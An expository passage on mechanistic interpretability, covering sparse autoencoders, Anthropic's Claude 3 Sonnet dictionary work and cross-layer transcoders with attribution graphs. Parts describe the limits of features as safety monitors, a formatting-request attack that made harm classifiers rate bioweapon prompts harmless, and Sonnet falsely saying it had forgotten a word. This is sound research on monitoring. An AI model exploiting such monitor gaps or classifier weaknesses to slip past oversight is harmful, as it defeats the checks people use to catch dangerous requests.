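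Cunningham and colleagues report perplexity, which doesn't rely on this baseline. It rose from 25 to 40 when they replaced the second-layer residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token, so that probability fell by more than a third. This result is only roughly comparable to Anthropic's, because the whole model depends on the residual stream, whereas a one-layer transformer can predict a good deal without its MLP.

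### Feature splitting

The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The three base64 features respond to different things. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token, because two digits in a row would form a single token, so the token after a one-digit token won't begin with a digit. The third feature puzzled the team until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to check whether the model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes other data, and this feature showed that it does.

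Other features split by topic. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing that makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger one has a version for machine learning that does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the largest has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

The researchers favored the explanation that the model has a fixed set of true features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary has one entry summarizing each cluster. If so, choosing the wrong size does little harm, because a smaller dictionary describes the same features in less detail. Anthropic therefore described dictionary size as a "knob" for adjusting the resolution.

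But the L1 penalty can cause splitting by itself. Suppose a model represents "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions of length one. When both are active, the activation is their sum, which has length √2 (about 1.41). A dictionary that describes this activation with two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an extra entry for "the in physics" incurs only 1.41λ and reconstructs the activation just as well. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) analyses the same kind of case and finds that the split version always has fewer active features. If the dictionary is large enough, the penalty therefore favours the combined entry whether or not the model has such a feature. In the same way, a dictionary could end up with an entry for "red circle" in place of separate entries for colour and shape.

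Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty might favour sparsity too strongly, but they thought some combined features were real. If the model kept "the" and "physics" entirely separate, it could only add its predictions for what usually follows "the" to its predictions for physics text. A combined feature can more precisely predict the words that follow "the" in physics, such as "Lagrangian". Each explanation may be true of some features, and the dictionary alone can't show which applies to a given one.

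A related effect makes it risky to assume that a property is absent because its feature is inactive. In what Lamsiyah and colleagues call absorption, a specialised feature also carries a broader property, and the general feature for that property stays off. The "al-" prefix looks like a mild case. Someone monitoring only the main Arabic feature would conclude that the model had not detected a very common piece of Arabic. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers a mathematical account of both effects. Dictionary learning reliably separates features when switching one off leaves the other free to take its full range of values. A general property and a special case of it don't meet this condition, because the special case can't occur without the general one.

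In May 2023 the team hoped to find the correct number of features by looking for the simplest description of the data. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it gives sparser codes, which take less. On artificial data, the best trade-off came exactly at the true number of features, and Anthropic wrote that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". By October it had dropped the measure because, on real activations, it did not generally agree with how interpretable the features looked. Cunningham and colleagues also found no natural stopping point. Sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly as they varied λ, which they took as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

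*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its experiments used small networks trained on tasks that need only a limited number of features. With the sparsity penalty λ at 0.1 or a little more, the autoencoder's feature count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 the count kept rising at every size tested, and at 10 the features disappeared. For a language model, where the true number of features is unknown, the count depends on the dictionary size and λ, both of which the researcher chooses.

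Bricken and colleagues recognised that asking for the correct number of features "may not be well-posed". This is a more basic problem for a plan to list every feature than the size of the list, because coarse and fine dictionaries give different lists.

Anthropic was nonetheless encouraged, and wrote that the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. For one MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron needs an autoencoder of about 20 billion parameters, which could cost more to train than the original model. Anthropic later trained far larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet.

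## Dictionary learning on Claude 3 Sonnet and what it missed

By late 2023 Anthropic believed that scaling dictionary learning to large models was more an engineering problem than a scientific one. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published on 21 May 2024, tested this belief on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier.

The team decomposed the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training the autoencoder takes less compute. The team also expected the middle of the model to contain its more abstract features. If a model computes a feature partly in one layer and partly in the next, which the team calls cross-layer superposition, the stream combines the pieces. An autoencoder at that point still misses anything later layers add.

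The autoencoder had nearly the same form as the one for the one-layer model, but the team no longer forced every dictionary direction to have length one. It multiplied each feature's penalty by the length of its direction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

This also stops the network from lowering its penalty by lengthening the directions. The team trained dictionaries of three sizes.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features, roughly |
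|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many entries as the middle one but only about four times as many live features. The team counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some features counted as dead may still work but respond to very rare things, since a feature that fires on one token in a hundred million has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample that size.

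On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active in each dictionary, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That leaves up to 35% unexplained, which is a large gap. Variance is based on squared distance from the average activation, so with 35% unexplained, the error is typically about 0.59 times as large as the activation's distance from that average.

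### Setting the training budget

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the size of the dictionary halves the number of steps. A dictionary with too few features can't describe the activations well, but making it too large leaves too few steps to train its features properly.

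The team trained autoencoders with many combinations of feature count and training steps, and noted which gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. The best numbers of features and steps also followed power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the team could extend the line to budgets too large to explore by trial and error. The team used this analysis to choose the number of steps for the largest dictionary, and a similar trend to narrow down the learning rate.

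This procedure finds the lowest training loss, which is only a proxy for what the researchers wanted. They had found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but had little confidence that loss was the best measure. One reason for doubt is that a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, improved their numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

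### The bridge and the buffer overflow

One feature in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. The feature also fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Russian, Korean and Greek. It fired on photographs of the bridge too, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

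To steer the model, the team split each activation x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the leftover error. It changed one feature's value in the reconstruction from f_i to a chosen value c, then added the error back unchanged. This amounts to

x' = x + (c − f_i) d_i

so the activation moves along a single direction. The team did this at every token. With the bridge feature at ten times the highest value seen in the training data, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

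Steering usually produced interesting effects only when a feature was set to values outside its natural range. The team suspects this is because a concept normally activates several related features, while steering changes only one. At around a hundred times the natural maximum, the model typically breaks down and may repeat one token indefinitely.

A direction's effect when steered this strongly may differ from its effect in ordinary use. Switching off a feature that is already active is a better test of its ordinary effect. The team tried this on a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that did most to favour "Sacramento" over "Albany" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect when the prompt was instead about the biggest rival of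 Bryant's team. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the original prompt, so the team would probably have missed it by looking only for strongly active features. The team admits that it partly cherry-picked this example. On some other prompts, the influential features represented only the input or the output, with no interesting intermediate steps.

The team found a second feature, for insecure code, by fitting a simple classifier to feature activations on examples of secure and vulnerable code. The feature also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The team tested steering on a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The unmodified model's code reserved 14 bytes, 13 for the characters and one for the zero that marks the end of a string in C, and released the memory afterwards. With the feature set to five times its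 maximum activation, the model's code reserved only 13 bytes, so the copy ran past the end of the buffer, and the code never released the memory.

The steered model wrote code that writes past the end of a buffer, a classic security hole, instead of talking about security. This suggests that Sonnet uses the same direction to recognise such flaws and to create them. A separate feature covers ordinary bugs, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero. When the team raised that feature's activation, Sonnet predicted an error message for correct code. When they made it negative, Sonnet predicted the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

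None of this shows that Sonnet tends to write insecure code. *Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Sonnet's training text contained many stories of betrayal and killer robots, so it would have features for such things regardless of how it behaved. The team also writes that it has not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

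Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, for entrapment, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team offers a harmless explanation for these sinister-looking results. Sonnet might use a feature for dangerous AI when it explains that its training made it harmless.

The researchers chose most of these examples because they were clear, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Features again did significantly better on average in the automated test of explanations, this time with Claude 3 Opus. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so dictionary learning was not just rediscovering single neurons. Cammarata's later claim that most neurons are clean could still be true, because a feature in the stream could combine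 the outputs of several clean neurons. But the team also inspected 50 random neurons and found that they typically responded to several unrelated things.

### Testing the dictionary for completeness

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team wanted to know whether its dictionaries had a separate feature for each of these places.

Each test gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept in the phrase. A feature for mid-twentieth-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would not count.

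Even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32.

The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data. Frequently mentioned concepts almost always had their own feature, and rarely mentioned ones seldom did. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

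The cause of this pattern is less clear. The autoencoders' training text was much like Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. Sonnet may never have formed a feature for an obscure element, or it may have formed one that the autoencoder saw too few examples to find. The counts are also rough, since a search for the metal "lead" finds the verb as well.

The dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. If Sonnet represents some boroughs this way, they have no individual features to find. The test would also miss a borough whose own feature ranked sixth or had a vague explanation. The missing 40% of boroughs therefore lack an obvious feature of their own, but the autoencoder may have overlooked fewer real features than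 that.

If the pattern continues, it gives a rough price for a longer list. To find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the team would expect to need about a billion live features, or 83 times as many as its largest dictionary had. If an autoencoder must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow by the same factor. Cost depends on features multiplied by steps, so it would rise by about

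83² ≈ 7,000

times. The scaling-law experiments favoured slightly slower growth in training steps, so this may be somewhat too high. The dictionary itself would also be enormous. Anthropic keeps Sonnet's size secret, but for a model as wide as GPT-3, a billion features would take about 25 trillion parameters, roughly 140 times as many as GPT-3 has. That would cover only one point in the network.

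The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Extracting them from every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than was used to train the model, which the team called untenable. It hoped for autoencoders that run only part of their dictionary on each token, or that learn rare features from less data.

Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts, so any dictionary small enough to train in practice will be weakest on the rare triggers and plans that an audit may need to find.

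### Dark matter and the next hurdles

In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, Olah argued that the missing features might greatly outnumber those his team had found. The largest dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge extended to small coffee shops there, and it could answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each rarer. The team was also clearly a long way from extracting a "Chris Olah" feature, though Claude had information about him.

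He called such features "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly but can detect by its influence. They might be the vast majority of a model's features, although each would be less important because it is so rarely active. Unless dictionary learning became orders of magnitude more efficient, researchers might never be able to extract features below a certain frequency.

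The weak step in this argument is its assumption that each place has its own feature. A model can represent a fact without a dedicated feature for it. Sonnet might recognise a café from features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, just as Pythia can identify an athlete from separate vectors for a first name and a surname. The frequency threshold is firmer evidence because the team measured it in three dictionaries, but it also covers only concepts that people have named.

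Another of Olah's notes, "The Next Five Hurdles", looked at what else stood in the way. A year earlier, he wrote, he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem. After the progress on superposition, he saw five further hurdles before researchers could have a mechanistic understanding of neural networks. He was fairly optimistic about them, because superposition had often held up work on everything else, whereas researchers could tackle these in parallel. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already described several obstacles of this kind:

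- Dictionaries miss most of the features, and finding the rest costs too much.
- A model may spread one feature over several layers, since nothing in training requires it to stay in one.
- Features may be in superposition across attention heads as well as neurons.
- Some weights between features exist only because the features share space, like the strong negative connection in the toy absolute-value network.
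- A complete set of features and circuits would still be too large for people to study piece by piece.

The July notes also tested how reliably the known features fire. For each of four concepts from the May paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 short passages. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. For the other three concepts, brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, the paper's feature was inactive in most passages that scored at least 9 out of 10. The brain-science feature, for instance, did not fire anywhere in a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue.

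Other features, such as one that tends to fire very close to the word "brain", covered some of the instances the three features missed. But Anthropic could not account for every clear instance of a concept even by combining features. Claude 3 Opus's earlier ratings had shown that when a feature fires strongly, the text is about its concept. A safety monitor also requires a feature to fire whenever its concept appears, which these three features did not do.

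### Errors that a bigger dictionary would not fix

Missing rare features are unlikely to account for most of the 35% of variance that the reconstructions left out. If 300 active features explain 65% of the variance, explaining the rest would require about 160 more active features of the same average strength on every token. If each missing feature fires on one token in a billion, there would have to be about 160 billion of them. This rough calculation doesn't rule out a huge number of rare features, but causes that affect every token seem more likely.

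One such cause is the shrinkage seen in the triangle example, which the L1 penalty would produce even if the dictionary contained every feature. The team believed that shrinkage did significant harm regardless of how many features they found or how much compute they used.

Some of the error might also come from concepts that don't fit on single directions. In the July notes, Olah considered a hypothetical model that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. The days of the week would then form a continuous curve, and a dictionary with one direction per day would describe the points in between poorly. Olah thought most interpretability work could adapt to this, provided that features still combine by addition and become stronger by scaling.

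*Scaling Monosemanticity* also cites experiments by Wes Gurnee, who called the errors of sparse autoencoders "pathological". He found that these errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size do.

A missing rare feature affects only the few tokens where it would have been active, and more data and a larger dictionary might recover it. A systematic error can distort how the dictionary represents any token, even when the dictionary has all the right features for it, and fixing the error may require a different penalty or a different type of autoencoder. Successful steering reveals little about this error because the steering method adds it back unchanged. Anthropic's later attribution graphs show it as separate error nodes.

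### Features against ordinary probes

Researchers were using linear probes, a simpler way to find meaningful directions, long before sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. It takes little compute and involves no reconstruction error, but it needs new labels for every concept, while a dictionary provides millions of features at once.

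The May 2024 paper compared features with steering vectors built from very few examples. The team took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked and the feature had been easy to find from one or two examples. For each case, it built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. These vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases and did not work usefully in the other five, which included secrecy and sycophancy. The comparison favours the features because the team chose cases where steering with the feature had already worked. The team also noted that other methods may do as well or better when more examples are available.

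In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported a fuller comparison in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on either feature activations or raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On artificial test prompts, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better, provided the classifier used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On the dataset labelled "human", raw activations did slightly better.

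Features had a clearer advantage on prompts that looked very different from the training data. The researchers translated one test set into other languages and encodings, such as Korean, Hebrew and base64. On this set, the feature classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the raw-activation classifier. However, the researchers had trained the dictionary that produced these features on a mixture that was 90% biology text. Results also depended on whether the text for the dictionary and the classifier used the same chat formatting as the language model's training data.

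The features also helped find a fault in the artificial data, where instructions about academic formatting, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers, mostly accompanied harmless prompts. One feature that fired on these instructions strongly predicted "harmless". The researchers added each of three formatting requests to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all 900 results as harmless. An attack using phrases suggested by the most important raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", was far less effective.

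The features revealed a weakness in both classifiers, but using features had not prevented it. Removing the formatting feature and retraining made performance worse on most test sets, probably because those sets contained the same misleading pattern.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did about as well as the classifiers trained on features or raw activations. The error therefore contains plenty of information about a subject that the dictionary covers well, and very rare missing features can't easily explain this. They suggested that shrinkage leaves part of each active feature in the error, but did not investigate further. They described raw activations as a strong baseline and probably the better choice where accuracy matters most.

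*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes built on autoencoder features on a much wider range of classification tasks, including ones with little data or unreliable labels, where a ready-made list of concepts ought to help most. The probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve results. Simple baselines could also find misleading patterns in data. These results are stronger evidence than Anthropic's single task, and they count against using features when researchers already know what they want to detect and have labels for it.

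The case for using features instead of probes is stronger when researchers don't know in advance what to label. In one test, the Anthropic team asked Sonnet to forget a word. Sonnet replied that it had, which was impossible because the word was still in its input. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Sonnet revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that the feature would be relevant, in which case they would have had no reason to build a probe for it. Anthropic later searched features in the same open-ended way when it audited models for hidden goals.

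## How an attribution graph is built

When Claude 3 Sonnet completed a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, Anthropic's dictionary showed that features for Bryant, California and Los Angeles were active together, but not whether the Bryant feature had activated the California feature or both had responded separately to the same words. Researchers could switch off one feature and watch the others, but with millions of features they can't find every connection this way.

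*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute the connections for a single prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influence one another and the model's next token.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

The MLP layers are the main obstacle to linking features. Suppose researchers train one sparse autoencoder on the activations before an MLP layer and another on those after it. An earlier feature affects a later one through many neurons, and each neuron is nonlinear, so the size of the effect depends on which other features are active. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(a + c − 1) from two features, a and c. If c is 1, raising a from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the output by 0.4, but if c is 0, the same change has no effect because the input to the ReLU stays below zero.

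Researchers can measure one feature's effect on another for a single prompt, but the effect may differ on other prompts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a later feature. A test on one prompt can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

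Their answer was the transcoder, which others had proposed but not explored. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. A transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

Training minimises the average of

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The transcoder is thus a much wider MLP layer in which only a few units fire at a time. It resembles the larger, sparser network that Elhage and colleagues suspected real models simulate.

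A feature's decoder vector d_i now goes into the residual stream, where later features read it. The direct contribution of feature *i* to the input of a later feature *j* at the same position, with encoder vector e_j, is

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

The dot product comes from the weights, so it describes the connection on every prompt, and only z_i changes between prompts. Replacing d_i with a token's embedding shows which tokens would activate a feature directly. For one feature in GPT-2, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature responds to Polish surnames before anyone had looked at example text.

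Transcoder features also seem about as interpretable as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Features that write to several layers

Researchers who train a separate transcoder for each layer find many of the same concepts in layer after layer. One reason is that in many transformers the residual stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so early information fades unless later layers write it again. A graph built from separate transcoders therefore contains long chains in which one feature activates near-copies of itself.

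Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single dictionary for several layers, called a crosscoder. In the basic version, one set of features reads from every layer,

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_e^ℓ x^ℓ + b_e)

where x^ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and a separate decoder for each layer rebuilds that layer's activation from f. The team has also trained crosscoders across two models in order to compare them.

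In their hypothetical example, two features are present at five successive layers, and the model combines them into a third, which is present at the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and many of the arrows between them would only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would simplify this circuit to three features and two arrows.

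On a real model with 18 layers, a crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as they did to reach a given loss. A later paper, *fmxcoders*, reports that only one or two layers on average effectively drive each feature of a standard crosscoder, even though the feature's decoder weights are spread across layers. This casts some doubt on how widely the features are shared.

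That criticism matters less for circuit tracing, where Anthropic chose a version in which each feature reads from only one layer. A feature that reads at layer 1 can write to all the later layers, so a researcher can trace its effect at layer 10 back to it in one step. Lindsey and colleagues warned that the resulting causal account probably differs from what happens in the model, where the layers in between may pass the information along.

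### Training the cross-layer transcoder

The dictionary behind Anthropic's graphs is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features at layer ℓ read from the residual stream x^ℓ:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_e^ℓ x^ℓ)

JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and passes its input through unchanged above it. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ adds up what features at that layer and all earlier ones write there:

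ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_d^(k→ℓ) a^k

The loss has a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output:

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

Here d_i^ℓ joins everything that feature *i* of layer ℓ writes to any layer, and c is a constant. The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off just below 1. If the quantity in brackets doubles from 3 to 6, the penalty rises by only about half a per cent. Each active feature therefore adds a nearly fixed amount to the penalty, which puts less pressure on strong activations to shrink than an L1 penalty does. In the Sonnet work, a tanh penalty had made features harder to interpret, but Ameisen and colleagues found that combining it with JumpReLU modestly beat the alternatives on reconstruction and sparsity.

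Anthropic's researchers trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a small 18-layer research model called 18L and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

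Each feature in a CLT needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, so the average feature has roughly half as many decoders as the model has layers. The team estimates that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU. They estimate about 3,800 hours for a CLT with five million features for the 9B version.

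### The replacement model

The team then builds what it calls the replacement model by replacing the outputs of all the MLP layers with the CLT's predictions and leaving attention unchanged. For 18L, the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The team made this test deliberately hard by using only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

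Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. Its errors compound because the team trained the CLT on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model the CLT's later features read from a residual stream altered by its earlier errors.

For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model with three corrections:

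1. It records the gap between the true and predicted MLP output, y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, for every layer and position, and adds it back as a constant.
2. It fixes each head's attention weights at the values they had in the original run.
3. It does the same for the number by which each normalization step, such as LayerNorm, divides the vector.

The local model now exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original on that prompt. Even an untrained CLT would match exactly, because the error terms would make up the whole difference, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. It does give the researchers an accurate starting point, and the size of the error terms shows how much the features leave out. The team compares this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it further away.

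The second and third corrections make the connections between features linear. Attention weights and normalization divisors normally change with the residual stream. When both are held constant, one feature's output affects the next feature's input only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

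### Computing the edges

The graph has four types of node. Feature nodes represent features active at a particular position, embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, and output nodes represent likely next tokens. Error nodes represent the differences between the true and predicted MLP outputs. They have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains them.

An edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

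E_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and

w_(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

is the strength of the path between them. The sum covers the layers ℓ from the source's own up to the one before the target's. The vector d_s^ℓ is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J_ℓ adds up all the routes from there to the target. Information can stay in the residual stream or go through attention heads, whose attention weights are now fixed.

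Suppose a source is active at 3. Its decoder overlaps with the target's encoder by 0.3 through the residual stream. A head that puts an attention weight of 0.5 on the source's position carries a further 0.2, which adds 0.1. The path strength is 0.4, so the source contributes

3 × 0.4 = 1.2

to the target's input. If a second source contributes 0.5 and an error node 0.3, the target's total input is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0. The first source supplies 60% of it, the second 25%, and the remaining 15% is unexplained.

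The edges add up exactly to the target's input, but the target's activation also depends on its threshold. If the threshold here is 1, the feature activates at 2.0. Without the first source, the input would be 0.8 and the feature would switch off, although that source supplied only 60% of the input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, splits up the input for the same reason. The sum is exact and stays informative even when the feature is inactive.

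In practice, researchers use a single backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, to get the path strengths from all of a target's sources at once, rather than multiplying out each route. The number of passes grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and reports that building one takes seconds for an open model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

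### Pruning by indirect influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the team needs to know how much each node affects the output along all paths, including those through other features. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to one. If A is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Their total is the indirect influence matrix:

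B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's importance is its entry in the output token's row of B. If there are several output tokens, the team averages the node's entries from their rows, weighting each by that token's probability.

To continue the example, suppose the output token gets 50% of its input from the target feature, 20% directly from the first source and 30% directly from the second. The importance of each node is then

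- target feature: 0.5
- first source: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.5
- second source: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.425
- error node: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075

The second source has the stronger direct edge to the output, but the first has more influence overall because it also acts through the target feature. To test this measure, the team removed features one at a time on 20 prompts. Indirect influence predicted the change in the model's output better than the direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation strength.

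By default, the algorithm keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then removes weak edges between them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues report results for one acronym prompt at four settings. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from non-error nodes, counting pruned nodes as errors.

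| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

With absolute values, an edge that suppresses a feature counts as much as one that activates it. Importance therefore has no sign, so a highly ranked node may be suppressing the token the model chose.

Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser CLT. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode compared this approach with pruning. They recommend combining the two by training a CLT with about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

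### Supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. The team's main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the team groups them into one supernode.

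The simplified graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. These in turn activate features that promote "DAG" as the output. Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, probably because it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to.

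Researchers make these groups by hand, based on the question they want to answer. The team tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings it needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. Simplified diagrams still reflect some judgement about which differences between features matter. The team did not try to measure how much of the model's behaviour its diagrams explain.

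### Testing a graph by steering

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so the team tests whether it also holds for the original model. They steer the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Features that write to several layers complicate this. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and part of what layer 3 writes is the model's own response to layer 2. Adding the feature's change at both layers while the model runs would count some of its effect twice. The team avoids this double counting with a method called constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model respond only after that range.

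In the acronym example, the team reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode. Doing this to the features for a word suppressed those for its first letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA".

The team ran the same kind of test on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which 18L completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph shows one path from "plays" and "sport" that promotes sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" through features for basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path affected the output strongly and the other path less. This agrees with *Summing Up the Facts*, which describes separate attention heads that respond to the question and to the athlete.

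If the graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A will almost always suppress B, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed path between them. So the experiment mainly tests whether the effect continues from B to C and to the output. The team also had some freedom in running the tests. It used whichever range of layers had the largest effect on the output, and sometimes had to push features well past zero. Reversing the one feature for saying "A" as the second letter barely changed the output, and the team saw an effect only at five times that strength.

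In a broader check on 20 prompts, the team removed each feature in the graph in turn, rather than choosing paths by hand, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. So the graphs are fairly good at ranking features by their influence on later ones, but worse at predicting the size of an effect, especially many layers later.

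### Cross-layer features, per-layer features and neurons

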